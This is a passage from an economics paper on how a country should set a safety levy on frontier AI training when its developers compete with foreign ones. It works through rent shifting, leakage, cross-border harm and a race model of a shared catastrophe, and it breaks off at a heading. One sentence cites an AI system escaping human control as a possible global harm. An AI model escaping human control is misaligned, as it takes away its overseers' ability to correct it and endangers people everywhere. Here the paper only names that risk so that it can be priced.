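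Suppose *n* home developers sell *q* units each and compete with *m* foreign developers. The price *P* is again *A* minus total supply. Each home developer stops expanding where *P − c − t = q*. If the home developers together supply one more unit, the foreign developers cut their combined supply by *m/(m + 1)* of a unit, so total supply rises by *1/(m + 1)* and the price falls by the same amount. The country loses that amount on all *nq* units that its developers sell, so it does best where *P − c − d = nq/(m + 1)*. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

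*t = d − q(m + 1 − n)/(m + 1)*.

The levy should equal the Pigouvian rate, *d*, when the home country has exactly one more developer than its foreign rivals combined, as with three home developers against two foreign ones. With three against one, it should be *d + q/2*. With one on each side, the familiar discount applies and the levy should be *d − q/2*.

The table gives the best levy for a harm of 3 million dollars a unit when *A − c* is 12 million.

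| Home developers | Best levy against one foreign developer ($ million) | Best levy against two foreign developers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.13 |

When there is only one home developer, a second foreign rival raises the best levy from 1.5 million to 2 million. The discount grows from a half to two thirds of *q*, but the developer sells only half as much, so there is less profit to protect.

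Each home developer ignores the profit that its extra sales take from the others. A levy above the harm counters this by making them all sell less, as a cartel would. Foreign customers pay the higher prices, so here too the argument weakens as more customers live at home. In the three-against-one example, the optimal levy no longer exceeds the harm once about 15 percent of customers are domestic.

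Home developers also compete for inputs. Brander describes a model by Dixit and Grossman in which several export industries draw on the same limited supply of scientists. One industry can then expand only by taking scientists from another, so if the industries are alike, a uniform subsidy shifts no profit from abroad. If frontier developers at home bid for the same researchers and chips, much of a discount on the levy may go to higher salaries and chip prices. The case for a discount is somewhat stronger if the discount attracts researchers from other countries.

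### Strategic research and development

The simple models treat training as routine production, but it also works as R&D that can persuade rivals to hold back.

Ulph (1996), in *Environmental Policy and International Trade when Governments and Producers Act Strategically*, modelled two producers in different countries that sell the same good in a third. The governments first set pollution taxes or standards, then the producers choose how much cost-cutting R&D to do, and then how much to produce. As in Ulph's 1994 paper, strategic R&D gave governments less reason to weaken environmental policy, but each government's best policy was still too weak. Weaker policy also gave producers more reason to overinvest in R&D. Welfare was lower when governments and producers both acted strategically than when only one side did.

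In Ulph's version without strategic R&D, the best pollution tax is below marginal damage by a fifth of the producer's output, compared with half of output in the simple levy model. Ulph's discount is smaller because producers can clean up as well as cut production, and a lower tax gives them less reason to clean up. Governments also distort policy more when they use taxes than when they set emission standards. A producer under a fixed standard has to clean up the pollution from every extra unit it makes, so it responds less to a change in its rival's output, and the rival's government has less to gain from provoking a response. A cap on a developer's total risk might therefore give governments less reason to distort policy than a levy would.

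R&D also weakens the case for a surcharge under price competition. Brander reports a model by Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger in which firms invest in uncertain cost-cutting research and then compete on either quantity or price. If research lowers expected costs without changing how widely they vary, more research by one firm leads its rival to do less in both cases, because a firm that expects to lose sales has fewer units to save on. A government with a single home firm therefore has reason to subsidise R&D even if the firm later competes on price, which implies a discount on the safety levy.

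The formula with a surcharge fits a levy that rises with each sale, such as a charge on tokens. A charge on a training run, once paid, does not raise the cost of serving another customer. It can still affect prices if it makes the developer train a weaker or less efficient model, but its effect on the rival's research may matter more. Bagwell and Staiger's result is also limited, because competition among several home firms can again justify a tax, and research that makes costs more variable changes the incentives.

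### Entry and network effects

A surcharge can also fail because higher prices attract new competitors. *Endogenous Market Structures and Strategic Trade Policy* (Etro, 2011) models a market that foreign firms enter until the last one only breaks even. A change in home policy then alters how many foreign firms enter, but not how much each produces or what price it charges. If the home firm raises its price, the extra profit goes to new entrants. The home firm can earn more than a normal return only by winning a larger share of the market, so the best policy is a subsidy under both quantity and price competition.

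Adding harm to Etro's version with identical products and rising unit costs gives a best levy of *t = d − q*. The discount is twice as large as in the contest between two developers. The number of home developers no longer affects the levy, as long as some foreign firms enter, because entry holds the price steady however much each home developer sells. But if home developers can also enter freely, they compete away the profit the discount was meant to capture.

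Free entry may also change which country has the weaker rules. *Strategic Environmental Policies in the Presence of Foreign Direct Investment* (Kayalica and Lahiri, 2001) compares a country whose exporter is foreign-owned with one whose exporter is domestic. The first country gains jobs but not profit from its exporter. It sets the stricter pollution limit when the number of firms is fixed, but may set the looser one when foreign firms can enter and exit freely.

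Entering frontier AI development is expensive. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, cite an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4 costs more than 100 million dollars. Brander points out that when entry costs are high relative to the market, established firms can earn large profits even when others are free to enter, because a newcomer would expect a loss. In that case, the models with a fixed number of developers are a better guide than Etro's. Over several years, though, a high price may bring in companies that already own data centres.

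Network effects work in the same direction as free entry. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* assumes that each unit sold raises what customers will pay for that developer's product. If the increase is *w* million dollars in the quantity model with one developer on each side, and the developers take customers' expectations about the number of users as given, the discount grows from half of *q* to *q × (w + 1/(2 − w))*. At a *w* of 0.25, that is about four fifths of *q*. The developer ignores the value that its extra users create for other users, but the government can take it into account.

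The paper studies a country that buys from a home firm and a foreign one, while both governments subsidise R&D. When network effects are strong and the products are poor substitutes, the best policy can be to subsidise the foreign firm's sales rather than tax them, and the competing policies may leave both countries better off. When network effects are weak, the same policies lower total welfare. Good evidence on whether AI models gain value from having more users would therefore matter for the levy. Strong sales alone would not show this, since a model may sell well only because it is capable.

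### What kind of market is frontier AI?

Developers publish prices per token and sometimes cut them, which looks like price competition. Qian and colleagues describe a market in which a few providers charge for each use of a model and for fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). But their formal model has only one provider, so it can't show how providers respond to each other.

Posted prices do not establish that developers compete on price rather than quantity. *Inferring Conduct to Guide Strategic Trade Policy* (Bian, Head and Orr, 2025) gives the example of airlines, which post fares but also choose how many flights to run and how large the planes are. Carmakers suggest retail prices but also decide how many cars to send to each dealer. A cut in token prices is not conclusive either, because prices also fall under quantity competition when costs fall or capacity grows.

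David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 how price competition can produce the same result as quantity competition. In their model, two firms first build capacity and then set prices. Suppose two AI developers have each built capacity for 4 units at 6 million dollars a unit, and serving customers costs nothing extra. If customers buy 18 − p units in total at a price of p million dollars, both developers can sell all their capacity at 10 million, for revenue of 40 million each. A developer that cut its price to 9 million could still sell only 4 units, so its revenue would fall to 36 million. If it raised its price to 11 million, it would sell 3 units and earn 33 million. Neither developer gains by changing its price, and the outcome is the same as if they had chosen quantities.

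This may well describe frontier AI when computing capacity is scarce. Developers order chips and arrange data centre space long before they serve customers, and a developer with no spare capacity gains little by undercutting a rival. Usage limits and waiting lists would be better evidence of a shortage than price cuts. If developers had plenty of idle chips, the model with a surcharge would fit better.

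But capacity is less rigid in AI than Kreps and Scheinkman assume. A developer can serve more customers with the same chips by making its model more efficient or moving chips from training to serving. The result also depends on which customers the cheaper seller serves when it can't serve everyone. If it serves those willing to pay most, the outcome matches quantity competition, but other ways of rationing can make the market more competitive.

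Customers may also find it hard to switch providers. In the arrangement Qian and colleagues describe, a customer's fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers, so a customer who switches has to redo the fine-tuning. This difficulty shrinks both the surcharge under price competition and the discount under quantity competition.

Counting developers doesn't settle the matter either, because one more or one fewer can change the answer. At least four American developers train large general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. China's include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. If there are four American and three Chinese developers of equal size, the formula for quantity competition gives a best American levy equal to the harm. With only two Chinese developers, the best American levy would be a third of *q* above the harm, and with four it would be a fifth of *q* below.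 For China, with three developers against four, the best levy is two fifths of *q* below the harm.

These counts show how sensitive the formula is, but they are too crude to set a rate. A developer with a small share of sales should count for less than the market leader, and how far Chinese models trail affects how many customers see them as real alternatives. Both countries also have large home markets, which lowers the best levy in every version of the model.

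### Setting a rate without knowing how developers compete

The table uses the example with price competition to show what a mistake would cost the home country. It compares the country's gain under price and quantity competition, keeping the same customers, costs and harm of 3 million dollars a unit.

| Levy ($ million) | Gain under price competition ($ million) | Gain under quantity competition ($ million) |
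|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (best under price competition) | 31.50 | 34.32 |
| 3.00 (equal to the harm) | 31.36 | 34.68 |
| 2.09 (best under quantity competition) | 30.81 | 34.83 |
| 0 | 28.00 | 34.02 |

The Pigouvian rate, which charges exactly the harm, costs the country about 0.15 million dollars under either kind of competition. The best rate for one kind costs 0.5 to 0.7 million if the other kind occurs. A government that thinks the two equally likely therefore does better with the Pigouvian rate than with either of the other rates.

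Mistakes can do more harm when policy responds only to trade rivalry. In one of Bian and colleagues' examples, a government that wrongly assumes price competition loses about 1.5 percent of its welfare from exports, while one that wrongly assumes quantity competition loses 4.4 percent. In another, which adds a small local competitor, wrongly assuming quantity competition leads to a loss of more than 20 percent. Even knowing the type of competition doesn't always determine whether to tax or subsidize exports. With Bian and colleagues' demand function, a country should tax exports under quantity competition if its only rival has more than half the market.

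Bian and colleagues offer a way to find out how firms compete. They estimate how customers respond to prices, then test whether those estimates change when they add the assumption that firms compete on price or on quantity. In simulations, a government that used the method made moderate gains. But the method needs data on prices and sales in several export markets, along with a tariff or something else that changes costs in only some of them. AI developers serve many countries from the same data centres, often at the same price, so suitable data may be hard to find.

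Theory shows that a foreign rival does not always justify a lower levy, but the evidence on frontier AI is too weak to establish that the levy should be above the Pigouvian rate. Scarce computing capacity, strategic R&D and easier entry favour a rate below the Pigouvian level, while price competition and a large number of home developers favour one above it. If the harm stays within the country, a government without reliable estimates of these effects has no good reason to adjust the Pigouvian rate for foreign competition.

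## How does the answer change when the harm is global?

A pathogen designed with the help of AI, or an AI system that escaped human control, could kill people in every country, wherever the developer had trained the model. Training abroad endangers people at home just as domestic training does. If a levy only moves training abroad, the home country loses the business but is still exposed to the danger. Its government therefore has a reason to charge less than the Pigouvian rate, even if it doesn't care about winning profit from foreigners.

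### A levy when each unit harms both countries

This example uses the earlier contest between one home and one foreign developer, which choose quantities and sell only in a third country. *A − c* is again $12 million, and the foreign developer pays no levy. Each unit of training now does $6 million of harm wherever it takes place. Half of it falls on the home country and half on the foreign one, so the harm per unit to people at home, *h*, is $3 million.

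The home country's gain is its developer's profit before the levy, minus the harm at home from all training:

*(A − c − q₁ − q₂) × q₁ − h × (q₁ + q₂)*.

Let *L* be leakage, the share of a domestic cut that extra training abroad replaces. As before, the foreign developer adds half a unit for every unit the home developer gives up, so *L* is one half. An extra home unit therefore raises total training by only *1 − L*. It adds *(1 − L)h* to the harm at home and lowers the price by *1 − L* instead of 1. The country does best where

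*A − c − 2q₁ − q₂ + L·q₁ − (1 − L)h = 0*.

The developer stops expanding where *A − c − t − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0*. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

*t = (1 − L)h − L·q₁*.

The home developer sells *q₁ = (12 − 2t)/3* units, as before. Solving the two equations gives a levy of −$0.75 million, a subsidy. The table shows the steps from the global Pigouvian rate to this levy.

| What the home government takes into account | Levy ($ million per unit) |
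|---|---|
| All harm, in both countries | 6 |
| Harm at home only | 3 |
| Harm at home, after leakage | 1.5 |
| Harm at home, after leakage, and profit won from the foreign developer | −0.75 |

With no levy, the home country loses $8 million because the harm outweighs its developer's profit. The best subsidy reduces that loss only slightly, to about $7.9 million. When the harm stayed at home, charging the national Pigouvian rate of $3 million cost the country half a million dollars compared with the best levy. When the harm is global, it costs more than $3 million, because the home developer gives up half its sales while total training falls only from 8 units to 7.

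### Why harm from abroad lowers the levy at home

When harm stayed within borders, a loss of $3 million per home unit justified a levy of $1.5 million. When harm is global, the loss per home unit is the same, but the government prefers a subsidy because foreign units now harm the home country too. The home country therefore gains in safety whenever its own developer displaces a foreign unit.

Long and Soubeyran (1998), in *Pollution, Pigouvian Taxes, and Asymmetric International Oligopoly*, derived a tax rule that covers both cases. Their model has any number of firms in two countries, with different costs and different emissions per unit of output, and a coefficient for how much of the foreign pollution reaches the home country. In the two-developer example, suppose a foreign unit does *r* times as much harm at home as a home unit does. The best levy becomes

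*t = (1 − rL)h − L·q₁*.

| Harm at home from a foreign unit, compared with a home unit (*r*) | Best levy ($ million) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| Half as much | 0.38 |
| The same | −0.75 |
| Twice as much | −3 |

The first row covers harms such as exhaust from a data centre's generators, and the third covers a risk of human extinction. The last row would apply if the foreign developer took fewer precautions, or if its government were likely to turn its models against the home country. In that case, the extra danger from abroad cancels all the danger the levy removes at home, so the best policy is the same $3 million subsidy as when training does no harm.

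This formalizes the familiar argument that a careful country should stay ahead because a careless one will otherwise take its place. The argument holds if foreign training really is that much more dangerous and expands when home training shrinks.

### Both governments acting alone

If the foreign government follows the same reasoning, each country subsidises its developer by $0.6 million a unit. Each developer then sells 4.2 units, and each country loses about $10.1 million, compared with $8 million if neither had intervened.

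A levy of $3 million in both developers' countries is best for the world as a whole, counting customers in the third country. An extra unit is worth its price to the customer who buys it, so the world does best when the price is $6 million above unit cost, at 6 units in total. With no levy, the developers already hold supply to 8 units, at a price $4 million above cost, so a levy of $3 million is enough to bring supply down to 6. The levy equals one country's share of the harm only by coincidence. The rule is *t = 6 − q*, where *t* is the levy in millions of dollars and *q* is each developer's output, so with seven equal developers the best rate for the world would be about $5.1 million.

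| Levy in both countries ($ million) | Total units | Gain of each producing country ($ million) | Customers' gain ($ million) | World's gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 8.4 | −10.1 | 35.3 | 15.1 |
| 0 | 8 | −8 | 32 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 7.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The global Pigouvian rate of $6 million does no better for the world than having no levy, because it cuts supply too far. The two producing countries would still prefer it to $3 million, and would most prefer $7.5 million, because foreign customers pay the higher prices. Lapan and Sikdar, in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Market Share Rivalry under Differentiated Bertrand Oligopoly*, find the same tendency when firms compete on price. Two exporting countries that cooperate always price emissions above their joint damage.

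### When the harm is very large

Solving the two-developer model for other levels of harm gives *t = 0.75h − 3*, as long as the home developer still sells something.

| Harm at home per unit, *h* ($ million) | Home units sold | Levy after leakage alone ($ million) | Best levy ($ million) | Best levy as share of *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 | below zero |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
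| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 50% |

Rent shifting fades as the harm grows, just as it did when the harm was local, but leakage removes the same share of the harm at every level. The levy therefore rises towards half of the national Pigouvian rate but not beyond it.

The same happens with the earlier training run that does $3.4 billion of harm at home and brings its developer $1 billion in profit on foreign sales. Leakage of one half lowers the levy by $1.7 billion and rent shifting lowers it by another $0.5 billion, leaving $1.2 billion. If the risk is ten times as large with the same profit, leakage lowers the levy by $17 billion and rent shifting still lowers it by $0.5 billion. An error in the leakage estimate could therefore change the levy by billions of dollars.

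Leakage is complete when foreign developers replace every unit of training given up at home. In that case, a domestic levy of any size leaves total harm unchanged, so the harm gives no reason to impose one. This is true whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten, which is why people who agree that training is extremely dangerous can still disagree about whether one country should tax it.

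The number of foreign developers matters too. With *m* of them, leakage in the quantity model is *m/(m + 1)*, so it rises from one half with a single foreign developer to three quarters with three. For *n* home developers selling *q* units each, the best levy is

*t = [h − (m + 1 − n)q]/(m + 1)*.

When four American developers compete with three Chinese ones of equal size, the rent-shifting term disappears, as it did with local harm, but the best American levy is only a quarter of the national rate. Long and Soubeyran point out more generally that a country with many firms may still want a tax below its own damage when foreign pollution reaches it.

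These leakage rates follow from assuming that foreign developers can expand at a constant cost per unit. If the foreign developer's cost of an extra unit rose by $1 million with each unit it supplied, as it might when chips are scarce, a single rival would replace only a third of each unit cut at home instead of half. A later section covers the evidence on actual leakage.

### What the literature on cross-border pollution adds

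*International externalities and optimal tax structures* (Markusen, 1975) examines which taxes are best for one of two trading countries when each country's production harms the other. It also considers a government that has several problems to solve but only one policy instrument. A government that relies on a safety levy is in that position, because it uses the levy to charge for harm from home training, hold back foreign training and shift profit. The rate that suits one purpose is wrong for the others.

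Markusen found that when a country has only one instrument, the ranking of the possible taxes depends on which good it imports and which it exports. In *Agricultural trade liberalization and strategic environmental policy*, Glebe and Latacz-Lohmann (2004) explain why this is so for a large country in a competitive market. An importer wants a lower pollution tax because more home production lowers the price it pays abroad, while an exporter wants a higher one to raise its selling price. If the country can also set a tariff, it uses the tariff to influence the price and returns the pollution tax to the Pigouvian rate. However, their model leaves out harm that crosses borders, so the tariff has no role in reducing foreign pollution.

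Global harm also changes the balance between Kennedy's two effects, rent capture and pollution shifting. In the formula with *r*, moving one unit of training abroad spares the home country *(1 − r)h* of harm. When the danger is the same wherever training takes place, *r* = 1 and the home country is spared nothing. Pollution shifting then no longer offsets rent capture, so it is reasonable to expect governments to undercut each other's levies more when the harm is extinction risk than when it is smoke.

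Price competition changes the result, as it did for local harm. In the earlier example, where the cross-price effect *b* is 0.5 and harm that stays at home justifies a levy of $3.75 million, a foreign developer that gains customers also does harm at home. Leakage is *b/(2 − b²)*, or 29 percent, and the best levy becomes

*t = (1 − L)h + q₁ × b²/(2 − b²)*,

which is $2.95 million, just under the national Pigouvian rate of $3 million. Lapan and Sikdar reach a similar conclusion for two countries that share the pollution. The wish to raise export prices pushes each country's emission tax above its own damage, but leakage can pull the tax back below it.

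They also find that if each government issues a fixed number of permits that firms can't trade across borders, emissions abroad cannot rise when the home country cuts its own, and the permit price is always above domestic damage. The equivalent for AI would be a fixed foreign cap on training. If the cap were binding, *L* would be zero in the quantity model, and the best home levy would rise from −$0.75 million to the full $3 million. A foreign levy does not have this effect, because a developer can pay it and expand.

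### Would foreign governments follow or free-ride?

So far the foreign developer has responded to prices, but its government has mostly not reacted. *Trade and Transboundary Pollution*, an early paper by Copeland and Taylor, models many countries and assumes that each government takes pollution elsewhere as fixed. Each government then charges only for the marginal damage to its own people, which is the $3 million in the first table. Copeland and Taylor found that free trade raised world pollution when countries' incomes differed widely, because the dirtiest industries moved to countries with weaker rules.

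A decade later, Copeland and Taylor (2005) asked in *Free trade and global warming* how a government would change its own policy after another country cut its pollution. They show that without trade, a country always responds to a foreign cut by polluting more, because its people give up part of the environmental gain in exchange for more goods. World pollution still falls because they give up only part of it.

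Trade makes the response less certain. The cut raises the world price of polluting goods, which encourages producers elsewhere to make more of them. But a country that exports those goods also becomes richer, and its people may want to spend some of the gain on a cleaner environment. People also buy less of the more expensive goods and value the environment more. If these effects are strong enough, foreign emissions fall and leakage is negative. In the simplest case, where a country makes only the polluting good and each ton of emissions does the same damage, it cuts emissions if its willingness to pay for a clean environment rises by a larger percentage than its income.

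With leakage of −0.2, the harm part of the home levy would be $3.6 million, more than the country's own loss per unit. Negative leakage seems unlikely to arise in AI through income alone. An American levy might raise the profits of Chinese developers, but those profits are a small part of China's income, and nobody has measured how much countries tighten the rules on AI training as they grow richer. The model also assumes perfect competition, so it has no rent for governments to compete for. It is useful here mainly for showing that leakage depends on politics abroad as well as on markets.

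In 1991, the economist Michael Hoel analyzed what happens when one country cuts emissions by more than its self-interest requires. If the other countries respond without negotiating, they pollute somewhat more, but total emissions still fall. If the countries later negotiate, the early cut can lead to a weaker agreement and leave total emissions higher than if every country had acted selfishly from the start.

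In the two-developer model, each country loses $8 million when there are no levies. A treaty setting a levy of $3 million would bring both losses to zero. If the home government instead commits to that levy alone, its country's loss grows to $11 million, while the foreign country goes from losing $8 million to gaining $4 million, because its developer sells more and total training falls. Matching the levy would then cost the foreign country $4 million, so it would have no reason to sign the treaty. The home government might do better to make its levy conditional on the foreign government matching it.

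### Whose harm should a government count?

The analysis above assumes that a government counts only domestic harm. Climate regulators have argued over that assumption for years in using the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Kotchen (2016), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, defines the domestic cost as the damage to one country and the global cost as the sum over all countries. The United States bore about $4.24 of a global cost of $40 a ton.

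American practice has changed with the party in power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), general guidance from 2003 directed agencies to focus on domestic effects, but the Obama administration adopted global figures for carbon in 2010. The first Trump administration returned to domestic figures, and a 2019 rule on power plants used $1 to $8 a ton. By 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency was using global estimates of $140 to $380 a ton for emissions in 2030. Counting global damage accounts for only part of the increase, because the agency also gave much more weight to future damage.

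In May 2025 Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, reversed the policy again. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider only the domestic effects of greenhouse gases unless the law required more. Agencies that still had to measure emissions were not to put a dollar value on them, because the estimates were too uncertain. A government that applied the same standard to AI would have no basis for a safety levy, since the probability of an AI catastrophe is much less certain than the damage from a ton of carbon.

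Supporters of domestic figures argue that a country's citizens pay for its regulations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has asked for at least a separate estimate of the benefits to Americans, so that they can see what they get in return. Critics whom Kotchen cites add that American regulators have traditionally compared domestic costs with domestic benefits, and that counting foreign benefits could divert a lot of money.

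Supporters of global figures answer partly that damage abroad also affects the home country. According to the magazine *Resources*, early domestic estimates included a simple fraction of the global cost, based on the US share of world output, which left out migration, trade and political instability. Supporters also appeal to reciprocity. Howard and Schwartz argue in *Think Global* that using the global figure benefits the United States because it encourages other countries to cooperate.

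Kotchen works out when reciprocity would make it in a country's interest to charge the global cost of its emissions. If other countries ignore what it does, self-interest supports charging only the domestic cost. If they respond with cuts of their own, or if countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish defectors, charging the global cost may be in its interest. To justify that charge through other countries' cuts, a country that bears $4.24 of the $40 cost of each ton would need them to cut more than eight tons for each ton it cut itself.

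There is also a moral argument that a government should not let its companies endanger foreigners for free. This argument seems stronger for a levy than for foreign aid, because the home developer creates the danger. But counting foreign harm does not by itself raise the levy to the global rate. In the two-developer model, a government that counted all $6 million of harm but only its own developer's profit would charge $1.5 million, because of leakage and rent shifting. A government that also gave full weight to foreign profits and customers would charge $6 million. At that rate, its own developer would sell nothing and the foreign developer would supply 6 units, which is the best total for the world. But elected governments are unlikely to choose that rate, because the home country's loss would rise from $8 million to $18 million.

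### How far national self-interest goes

A government that counts only the harm to its own people may still have reason to take strong action, if that harm is large enough. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, estimate that a ton of carbon costs the United States alone $226, out of $1,367 worldwide. Conventional methods put the American figure at $22. At the higher value, cutting emissions from 86 percent of the American economy pays for itself without any foreign cooperation. Their damage estimates have wide margins of error, and they assume that other regions' emissions stay fixed. If rising emissions abroad offset half of each American cut, the benefit to the United States would fall from $226 to $113 per ton.

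In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same reasoning to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Using published estimates, they put the combined risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at 1.85 percent over a decade. They propose protective measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion and, they judge, lower that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

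With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. The measures would save an average of 181,500 American lives, out of a population of 330 million. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted by 7 percent a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, well above the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would multiply the benefit by five.

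Even though the calculation ignores foreign lives and future generations, it supports far more spending than governments undertake. Its weak point is the estimated reduction in risk, which rests on judgement. AI safety research and governance are also a small part of the cost, at most $10 billion, and most of the money would go to defence against pandemics.

A vaccine or a safety technique still works when foreign developers train more, but a levy loses part of its benefit. A levy that cost Americans $400 billion and lowered the risk by 0.1 points without leakage would be worth $646 billion. Leakage of one half would cut that to $323 billion, and the levy would fail the test that this kind of spending passes. If it lowered the risk by 0.5 points without leakage, it would still pass easily.

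Even for spending, counting only one country's benefits rules out some worthwhile projects. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost would gain from it.

### One person in 24

About one in 24 people is American. If the run with a one-in-a-million risk endangers everyone, and every life counts equally, the harm rises from $3.4 billion to about $82 billion. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, the rate per 10¹⁸ operations rises from $3.40 to about $82.

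Valuing all lives equally is a choice. The $10 million value of a life is an American figure, and people in poorer countries can pay less to avoid risks. If a government valued lives in proportion to income, the US share of the harm would be closer to its share of world output, about a quarter, and the global figure would be near $14 billion.

| What the US government counts | Levy on the run ($ billion) |
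|---|---|
| Everyone, with equal value for each life | 82 |
| Everyone, with lives valued in proportion to income | 14 |
| Americans only | 3.4 |
| Americans only, after leakage of one half | 1.7 |
| Americans only, after leakage and rent shifting on $1 billion of profit | 1.2 |

The choice of whose lives to count changes the levy far more than rent shifting does. An $82 billion levy would be about eight times the cost of a $10 billion training run, and even a $1.2 billion levy would add 12 percent to that cost.

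The two-developer model overstates the home country's share of the harm by setting it at half. If only a 24th of the $6 million fell at home, the best policy would be a subsidy of $2.8 million a unit, almost the same as if training were harmless. Reciprocity would help only a little. If China matched every American cut one for one, the levy that best served American interests would be twice the national rate, which is still a twelfth of the global rate when all lives count equally. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people, so even a joint levy that covered every loss to both populations would leave out nearly four fifths of the harm.

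## What changes when training is a race and the harm is one shared catastrophe?

In the models so far, each unit of training supports one unit of sales and adds a fixed amount of harm to other people. That fits frontier training imperfectly. A developer that puts more compute into research mostly reaches the same capability sooner, which improves its chance of winning a prize such as market leadership. A catastrophe would also destroy the developer's own business, so the developer already has some reason to be careful. Finally, the models leave out time, although safety researchers can use every month of delay.

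Gan (2026) models training as a race that risks one shared catastrophe in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan does not consider a levy, but we can derive one from the conditions under which developers stop speeding up.

### Hazard, prize and the value of a month

The race starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Its total compute doubles every six months whatever it decides. Research speeds up as the models improve because they help do it.

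The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from using models of a given capability and builds up with time. The rest comes from training stronger models with unknown properties and builds up with each advance. Safety research reduces both parts. In Gan's calibration, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is *1 − e^(−H)*.

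If no catastrophe happens, every developer keeps a business of some value, and one also wins the prize. A month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by *e^k*, where *k* measures how sensitive the contest is to timing. Gan's value for *k* is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. In a race between three developers, one that is a year ahead of the other two wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The odds don't change if every developer arrives a month earlier.

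Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. Delay gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous advance, but it leaves people exposed for longer to the models that already exist. At racing speed in the calibration, the first effect removes 10.8 percent of hazard a month and the second adds 2.6 percent, so *V* is a little over 8 percent.

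### When developers stop speeding up

Suppose three equal developers are racing and one considers arriving a month later. Its models account for a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only a third of *V*. The developer loses 0.25 percent of its stake (the value it expects to end up with) because it gets the money later. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by 1.7 percentage points. If the prize is worth three times its other business, it loses another 2.5 percent of its stake. The delay is worthwhile only if a third of *V* exceeds the combined loss of 2.75 percent, so *V* must exceed 8.3 percent.

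For *N* developers, the condition is that each one stops speeding up where

*V = Nr + k(N − 1)p*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate and *p* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If a common rule binds all the developers, they count the whole of *V*, and the prize goes to one of them at any speed. They stop where

*V = r*.

As long as *V* falls when development slows, a lower stopping value means a slower race.

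| Developers | Stopping value (% a month) | Compute spent on research | Length of the race (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three, if speed won no prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 15 | 81% |

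The prize for speed accounts for either 91 or 39 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination, depending on the order of the calculation. Gan gets the higher figure by removing the prize first, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would achieve. The share falls to 39 percent if Gan first makes each developer count all the hazard from its own research and then removes the prize. The order matters because the two effects multiply, since a developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight, relative to that hazard, to everything it gains from speed.

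Safety work alone does not end the race. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute, racing developers put all their remaining compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same 25 percent safety share, the probability is 4 percent.

### How much rests on assumption

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario and takes several of them, including the three developers, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on research, then works backwards to the value of *k* that would make them do so.

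The result for coordinated developers extrapolates far beyond the industry's experience. In it, they spend less than a thousandth of their compute on research for almost six years and rely on compute growth for progress. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best outcome it could achieve would be a 30-month race with a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25 percent. The stopping value for three racing developers is then 1.7 percent a month instead of 8.3, and a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to about 4 percent. The prize accounts for 44 percent of the difference between racing and coordination, down from 65 percent, averaged over the two orders of calculation. The calibration fails below a full-speed risk of about 12 percent, because discounting and ignored hazard alone would push developers past the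 assumed speed.

The most important assumption for a levy is that safety knowledge keeps growing while developers wait. If it did not, delay would only prolong exposure to existing models, *V* would be negative, and a levy that slowed the race would make a catastrophe more likely. The length of the race matters too. With a 9-month race at the same total risk, the harm from longer exposure rises from 2.6 to 6.4 percent a month, while the benefit of more safety research hardly changes.

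### From stopping conditions to a levy

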